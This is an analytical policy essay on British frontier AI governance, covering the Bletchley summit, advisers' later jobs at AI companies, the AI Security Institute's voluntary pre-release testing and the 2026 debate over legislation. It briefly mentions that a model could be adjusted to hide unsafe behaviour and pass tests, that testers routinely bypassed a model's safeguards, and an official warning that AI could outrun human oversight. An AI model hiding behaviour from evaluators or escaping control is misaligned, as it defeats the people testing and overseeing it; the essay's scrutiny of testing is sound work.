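Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They wrote that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and gave examples such as a worker sacked by an algorithm. The AI Fringe, a programme of public talks in London that week, gave some of the people who were not at Bletchley a chance to speak.

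The critics' case holds even if catastrophe is possible, because ministers have limited time and the people whom existing systems harm can already be found and helped. The choice of risk also changes who counts as an expert and who has to answer for damage. AI companies are indispensable advisers on future models, but when the subject is an unfair decision about a loan or a benefit claim, the company that built the system, or the public body that used it, has to defend itself. British public bodies were already using algorithms to predict welfare fraud, as The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* pointed out.

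That article gave the critics their best example. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, created by the government in 2018, worked on the algorithms that public bodies actually used. In early September 2023, within days of naming the Taskforce's advisory board, the government closed the Centre's eight-member board without announcing it publicly. Lawrence, its interim chair, said that nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand. Another member told The Record that the old board had kept minutes and recruited through the standard public appointments process, while ministers would now consult individuals from a pool of experts.

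DSIT replied that the members had served fixed terms and that it was drawing on a broader range of expertise, including theirs. The Centre's decline had also begun well before Sunak took an interest in frontier AI. A former senior official said that by the time it was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the government no longer had a clear idea of what the Centre was for. Ministers had once considered making it legally independent, but earlier in 2023 they absorbed it into DSIT. The closure therefore looks more like the result of long neglect than a decision to make room for the Taskforce. That neglect still affected the Centre's work, including the scheme it had developed for recording government algorithms. Mian offered MPs the scheme as a sign of progress, but the unnamed board member was disappointed that the white paper had not promoted it.

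When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked about organisations that had felt left out, Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the division between present and existential risks had been "massively oversold". He said models were improving so quickly that some supposedly long-term risks might arrive soon. He added that the civil society groups at the summit did not belong to one camp, and that the companies also worked on bias. Clifford cited the summit demonstration of class bias in a model's advice as evidence that the organisers had not excluded the subject. He regarded unacceptable bias as a safety risk, and said delegates had also often raised the concentration of AI in a few companies.

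Other parts of the same hearing weaken Mian's answer. Clifford acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk. He said the hardest point to agree on was whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues at all. Negotiators would not have struggled over this if the press had largely invented the division. Sunak had also taken a side. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported in October that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". In her London speech, Kamala Harris urged more attention to near-term risks, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023).

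Hogarth defended the priorities by telling the Lords that a new team would achieve nothing if it tried everything at once. He said the Taskforce would deal with threats to national security first and build up its other work in parallel. Lawrence was sceptical and asked why the security work did not belong in the Ministry of Defence. He also said he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise when he had been advising it for seven years.

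Lawrence also gave the peers some funding figures. The Taskforce had £100 million, while UKRI, the national research funding body, spent roughly £7 billion a year. The government had just announced £30 million for a research hub on responsible AI, which received very little attention compared with the summit. By these figures, the Taskforce did not leave other research short of money. But it did take most of the political attention, which campaigners who wanted ministers to act on existing harms needed more than they needed research grants.

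The Lords committee eventually agreed that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. Like the campaigners, it wanted more effort on near-term risks, but it also wanted more on the economic opportunities of AI.

### Legacy, Musk and the jobs that followed

Sunak took office after the turmoil of the Johnson and Truss governments and had to call an election by January 2025. On AI he could look like a world leader and perhaps leave a legacy. AI could also bring business to Britain. On the summit's second day, the New Statesman described his strategy as light regulation and public investment, meant to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies.

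Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk that evening did the most to make the summit look like a bid for status in Silicon Valley. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) called the interview the biggest celebrity draw of the week. Musk's AI company, xAI, was one of the nine companies that had agreed that day to let governments test their models, so Sunak was asking friendly questions of a man whose products his officials were supposed to examine.

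Ambition of this kind is ordinary in politics and does not make a policy wrong. Focusing on AI was also a poor way to win votes. Polling quoted by the New Statesman found that 71 per cent of people wanted technology companies to put quality and safety ahead of speed, but the magazine expected the cost of living to dominate the coming year. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government likewise judged the summit a success that voters were unlikely to notice.

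The charge gained force in October 2025, when Sunak's part-time posts as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic became public. ACOBA, which had examined both posts, found in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) on the Anthropic post that, apart from possible encounters at large events, he had met the company once in office, at the May 2023 roundtable. It saw no suggestion that he had made any decision in expectation of the job. Anthropic had approached him only after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition. He told the committee that his pay would go to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

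Sunak's dealings with Microsoft were more extensive. He had announced a £2.5 billion investment by the company in November 2023, and ACOBA noted that some of his policies might have benefited it indirectly. But his government also passed a competition law in 2024 that could hurt Microsoft's cloud business. The committee again found no decision that he could reasonably be thought to have made with the job in mind.

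In both cases ACOBA barred him, for two years after he left office, from lobbying or initiating contact with the British government on the company's behalf, and from advising on bids for government contracts. He could advise only on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, where this did not conflict with his time as Prime Minister. Those limits ran out in July 2026, leaving only the ban on using privileged information, which has no end date.

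ACOBA's findings make a bargain unlikely, though the committee relied largely on what Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office told it. The findings do not rule out the possibility that Sunak favoured the industry because he admired it and wanted its good opinion, without having a particular post in mind. Giving the salary away is evidence against the suspicion that he wanted money, but critics had mostly accused him of wanting standing.

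Two people who had worked on Sunak's AI policy also went to Anthropic. Booth-Smith took a full-time job in external affairs there in May 2025. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025), he had answered an advertisement, and his only previous contact with the company was the May 2023 meeting, where he said nothing. ACOBA barred him from any engagement with the British government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left government, a stricter rule than it set for Sunak.

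Clifford followed in September 2026, becoming Anthropic's managing director of international affairs and dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, the public research funder, although it was a paying customer of Anthropic. Officials had known of the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, according to McDonald (2026), the science minister. Chi Onwurah, who now chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", and Clifford resigned from ARIA within days of the announcement. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* found no evidence of impropriety. The episode reveals more about how lax the rules were in 2026 than about the advice he gave in 2023, especially as he had since written an AI plan for the Labour government.

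People from Sunak's government did not generally move to AI companies. De Zoete returned to the civil service, and Ilott never left it. The Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck* records that Franck Petitgas, another of Sunak's special advisers, joined the investment company Blackstone. Donelan went to Fullbrook Strategies, which is not a technology company but may represent some. But three people close to the policy did end up at one company whose models the institute tests, and that is enough to explain why the suspicion persists.

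### Capture or persuasion

Hundreds of scientists and technology executives had already signed the statement on extinction risk when Sunak announced the summit, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The statement could have worried a Prime Minister who had never met an effective altruist. Civil servants had also been giving similar warnings, if Russell's account is right. However, the scientists' agreement was not entirely independent of the network, because effective altruist funders had paid for some of the research behind it.

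Lists of ties and counts of meetings cannot establish whether ministers were captured or persuaded. A captured minister and a persuaded one would both appoint people who shared their concern. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) shows how much access companies and others have gained to politicians in London and Edinburgh, but that access is compatible with either explanation.

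The advice that reached Sunak in May and June 2023 would be more revealing. Evidence of capture would include proposals that companies or their funders had drafted, or objections from officials that his advisers kept from him. If the arguments persuaded him on their merits, the files should show that intelligence and science officials had reached similar conclusions from their own evidence, and that someone had put the case to informed sceptics before he committed himself. It would also help to know whom DSIT considered for the advisory board and turned down.

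Judging by the public record, persuasion is a simpler explanation than the narrow circle for why Sunak took catastrophic risk seriously, but the narrow circle better explains why he spent so little time on other risks. The government has not published the advice or the list of candidates.

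## Whether voluntary agreements with AI companies were enough

AISI could test only what the companies agreed to show it, and three successive prime ministers left this unchanged. Sunak and DSIT held that the government should understand the most capable models before it wrote laws about them, and that existing regulators had enough powers until then. Critics on the Commons science committee, and later in the Labour Party, thought voluntary promises were a weak safeguard because companies could drop them. Ministers' own argument that competition would tempt companies to cut their own testing short partly supported the critics, since competition could also tempt companies to cut government testing short.

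### How the government got access

On 12 June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, according to TIME. They did not yet know whether they would receive the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, or only a connection to a model running on the company's computers. Someone with the weights can run the model in private, alter it and study its inner workings, while a connection only lets them send it questions and read the answers.

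The government asked the companies for their models' weights that summer, and they refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and a company that gave them to one government would find it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. They also concluded that they had to stay on good terms with the companies, because they relied on the companies' goodwill for models to test.

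When AISI tested a model over a connection, the company could watch the tests and adjust the model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass them. The two sides therefore agreed that the companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would not type classified information into the models. Clifford said at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing on 8 November that this "logging-free access" was also meant to stop the companies from using the government's questions in any later version of a model.

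The ban on classified information weakened the government's argument that only the state knew enough about weapons to test models properly. AISI's testers had to use substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gave detailed advice on one could do the same for the other. That inference is reasonable for general laboratory skills, but less so for knowledge specific to one pathogen. Classified knowledge could still help testers choose questions and judge answers. Irving also said that some experiments needed for more confidence in a model's safety could take place only inside the companies.

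On 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced a wider agreement. Nine companies agreed to work with the governments of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia, including their security agencies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford told MPs that testers should at least have a model in the form the public would get. They could test a chatbot by chatting with it. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, testers should try that too. If the company planned to publish the whole model, testers needed the whole model.

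Clifford called the agreement "a huge step forward" because it established that the state had a role in testing. But it had no legal force, so a company could legally leave it or hand over a model so late that the testers had little time.

### What AISI tested

Nearly six months later the agreement seemed to be working badly. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not let AISI test the new models they were preparing, and that Anthropic had released its latest models in March without letting AISI test them first. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. In May AISI published test results for five models without naming them, so readers could not work out which companies had cooperated. In its final report on AI that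 month, the science committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

Cooperation then improved. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, according to TIME, including at least three frontier models before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people told the magazine that the Gemini Ultra test, which had not been public knowledge until then, found no significant new risks. That test also fits Politico's account of DeepMind as the exception. Anthropic and OpenAI released the other two models after Politico's article appeared, so the complaint was probably fair in April and out of date by the autumn, though no law had changed in between.

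It is harder to tell what the testing achieved. AISI and its American counterpart published some findings from a joint test of a version of Claude. The model was better than any other they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards. But AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Security is a good reason to withhold a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard, which would help an attacker, but it does not explain why the public could not learn whether a company had fixed a fault. Companies have disclosed some of that information themselves. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had fixed weaknesses in its products after AISI reported them.

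In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of the trends in two years of testing. The tests covered more than 30 systems, according to *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025). Models were completing apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024. Sunak wanted the state to have this kind of knowledge. In 2026 the institute published work on how quickly models' cyber abilities were growing and whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

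To judge whether the voluntary system was reliable, one would need to know what share of important releases AISI saw in advance and how many days it had with each. The totals of 16 and 30 models are weak evidence of reliability, because a company that submitted four models and held back the most dangerous one would still raise the total.

The most recent evidence on access supports both sides. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that Britain had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Narayan (2026) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AISI, which now had more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had kept their access without a law, but three years after Bletchley they had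 needed to negotiate for it again, with a foreign government as well as the companies.

### Sunak's decision to wait

The March 2023 white paper set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, at first without legislation. They expected to give the regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later. This works well enough when AI has a definite use. A medical regulator, for example, can examine a program that reads scans. But a general-purpose model may not fall under any regulator until somebody puts it to a particular use.

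In August 2023 the science committee asked for a "tightly-focused" AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. The speech due in November would be the last before a general election, and the MPs calculated that if it left out an AI bill, no new law was likely before late 2025. They also worried that the European Union and the United States would set the standards in the meantime. Their proposal was modest. It started from the duty on regulators that ministers had already said they might need, and such a bill could have passed without requiring any company to give AISI access to a model.

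The King's Speech on 7 November 2023 did not include an AI bill. Sunak had just secured the voluntary agreement with the nine companies, and replacing it with legislation would have implied that he did not expect them to keep to it.

The government gave its fullest reasons in February 2024, in its response to the consultation on the white paper. It accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once people understood the risks better. It would consider binding rules for the most capable models only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, it had concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the problem, it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively, and it had found a targeted measure that would reduce the risk.

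These are sensible questions to ask before legislating, but ministers attached no date or measurable threshold to any of them, so nobody could show that it was time to legislate. Politico's report two months later directly addressed whether all the companies were keeping their promises, but it did not change the policy. By the end of 2024, AISI was working on part of the answer. It wanted to define "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate a severe risk and could trigger stricter rules.

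Sunak's government made more agreements in 2024. On 1 April, Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise. At the Seoul summit in May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set themselves.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

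In February 2024, while Labour was in opposition, its technology spokesman Peter Kyle said the party would replace the voluntary arrangement with a statutory code requiring companies to share their test results. Its manifesto for the July election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". A legal right of access might make AISI less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

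In Keir Starmer's first King's Speech, in July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it did not list a bill. In February 2025 Kyle, by then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work moved further towards national security and away from the harms that campaigners had raised before Bletchley.

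Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 without a frontier AI law in place. By October his ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). In a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833. He concluded that protection took expert institutions as well as laws (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He also said that Britain could not act as "an isolated island" because developers distribute some models openly, but he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

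The factory comparison is a good argument for AISI, but not for leaving it without powers, because the inspectors of 1833 had a law to enforce. Britain in 2026 had a capable body of experts but no statute giving it powers, which was the opposite of the problem Narayan described.

The government did try to take some powers over AI companies that month, by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment, tabled on 19 October, as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying it would let ministers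 inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused.

The two accounts are compatible, since a government can ask for wide powers and announce a narrow purpose for them. According to Smith's own explanation, a developer could come within the rules as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. That would protect essential services, but it falls short of a general duty on developers to let AISI test every frontier model before release. Smith also objected that Parliament would have very little time to examine the clause, a fair complaint whatever one thinks of the powers.

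### The argument in November and December 2026

On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the most detailed case yet against relying on voluntary cooperation. The MPs praised AISI's work but identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. They wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the public testers disagreed about whether a model was safe. The gaps included the lack of legal powers to obtain a model or halt its release, and the lack of defined risk thresholds, which AISI had been trying to develop two years earlier.

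The point about disagreement is the strongest of these. Access had been patchy but had mostly improved, and a company loses little by letting AISI test a model that it will release anyway. But if AISI found a serious danger in a model that a company wanted to sell the following week, it could warn the company and ministers could telephone the chief executive, but neither AISI nor ministers could stop the release.

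The institute itself soon gave ministers a reason to consider that case. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI and was now one of AISI's two directors, wrote to Burnham with his colleague Nate Burnikell on 29 November, and No 10 released the letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they said they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. In passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that present safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so the prospect of systems improving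 themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months".

AISI had measurements to support part of this warning. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks a model could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These figures are good evidence about hacking but do not measure loss of control, on which the directors were giving a judgement.

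Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, on 30 November. He said that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what he wanted other countries to agree:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
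- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

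At home, Burnham relied on persuasion. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman, all of whom Sunak had met in May 2023. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that international agreement would come before any dedicated British law. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders to meet in November 2027, but he did not propose a domestic law for the interim.

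Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the frontier models and no single country could pass such a law on its own. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials also feared AISI would lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Reynolds defended Britain's reliance on regulators for each sector. This had been Sunak's policy in 2023.

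Reynolds gave a new reason for not legislating, though. Sunak's ministers had said they would legislate once they understood the risks and found voluntary measures insufficient. If AISI's letter is right, existing safeguards may soon be inadequate, which was one of the conditions the ministers set in February 2024. Reynolds argued that Britain could not risk legislating even so, because it needed the companies more than they needed Britain. More research by AISI cannot answer that objection, which grows stronger as the models become more useful.

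The strength of the case for voluntary agreements now depends partly on how companies respond to regulation, and there is a little evidence on this. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. The EU, unlike Britain, has a law that places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The difference is fairly small, and the British figure shows that companies also hold models back for other reasons. However, these figures cover only releases to customers. A company could keep selling in Britain without sending AISI anything before launch, and a law would not prevent this unless it required companies to submit models for testing.

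Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right in law, since a country can regulate what companies sell to its citizens wherever the companies are based. Such terms would not cover a model that its developer never offered in Britain, and they would offer little protection against a model whose weights were already free to download. For the large American companies, the dispute is over whether they would give up British customers rather than accept a compulsory test. Several of them had already accepted a voluntary one, and the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called that same week for testing before release to become the norm. A narrow duty to give AISI access, with a fixed period for testing and no power to veto a release, would require little more than the nine companies had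 promised at Bletchley. It would also be a less burdensome way to test Reynolds's fear than a full licensing regime.
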